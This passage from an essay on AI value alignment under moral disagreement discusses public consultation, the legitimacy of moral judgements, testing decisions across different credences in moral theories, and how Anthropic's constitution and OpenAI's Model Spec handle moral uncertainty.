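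Consulting the public also depends on contested moral judgements. Someone has to decide whether to ask a system's users, the citizens of one country or everyone it might affect, and how to count animals and people not yet born, who cannot answer. A majority can also approve of a system that treats a minority unjustly. Democracies face the same difficulties and respond by combining votes with rights, courts and the chance to reverse decisions later. Someone who disagrees with a machine's credences cannot campaign against them as they could against a law, unless its designer or a government provides a way to do so.

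In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov hold that the people an AI system affects should have good reason to accept what it does, either because its moral judgements are well founded or because the process behind them is politically legitimate. They argue that current methods, such as crowdsourcing and training on human feedback, provide neither kind of reason in morally controversial cases.

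A survey of philosophers seems to do no better, because it has no political authority and does not show that the resulting judgements are well founded. Nobody knows how reliable the respondents are. One could object that this standard is too demanding, since few hospital committees could meet it either, but those committees usually answer to someone, and a patient can appeal to a court.

Expertise and legitimacy can also be combined. Governments often take advice from unelected scientific committees, while ministers remain responsible for the decision. Philosophers could advise a public body in the same way, for example on how serious a breach of confidence is under different versions of deontology. The body could then decide how much weight to give each theory and defend its decision in public.

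A designer who cannot wait for such a body can still use the surveys to find out which decisions depend on the credences. They could test each decision with the credences from 2009, those from 2020, and others well outside that range. If an act comes out wrong in every case and under several rules, the system can refrain from it even if the exact credences are unsettled. If the verdict changes, as it does in the example of the patient's secret, the system should refer the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it. That person may be no wiser than the system, but other people can question them, and their mistakes will not be repeated in every hospital.

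### What developers ask of their systems

Leading developers have not published a list of credences in moral theories for their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones, and to keep a calibrated uncertainty across different ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral intuitions as evidence even when they are hard to justify systematically.

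This resembles moral uncertainty as philosophers describe it, but without the arithmetic. Anthropic can ask for calibration, but it has no direct way to find out whether it has succeeded. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and nobody can check a credence in deontology this way.

Anthropic does not rely on Claude's moral uncertainty alone. Its constitution also sets a strong default toward conventional behaviour and lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions work like a deontological score so low that nothing else can outweigh it, but they do not depend on any credence in deontology. They are fanatical in the sense that worries Szabo and colleagues, but someone who thinks the prohibited acts are nearly always catastrophic can accept them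 whichever moral theory they favour.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on how its models discuss disagreement. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, it asks them to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not to steer people toward one. This works well when someone wants to understand a debate, but it helps less when a system has to allocate a drug, because describing the case for a lottery does not decide who gets treated.
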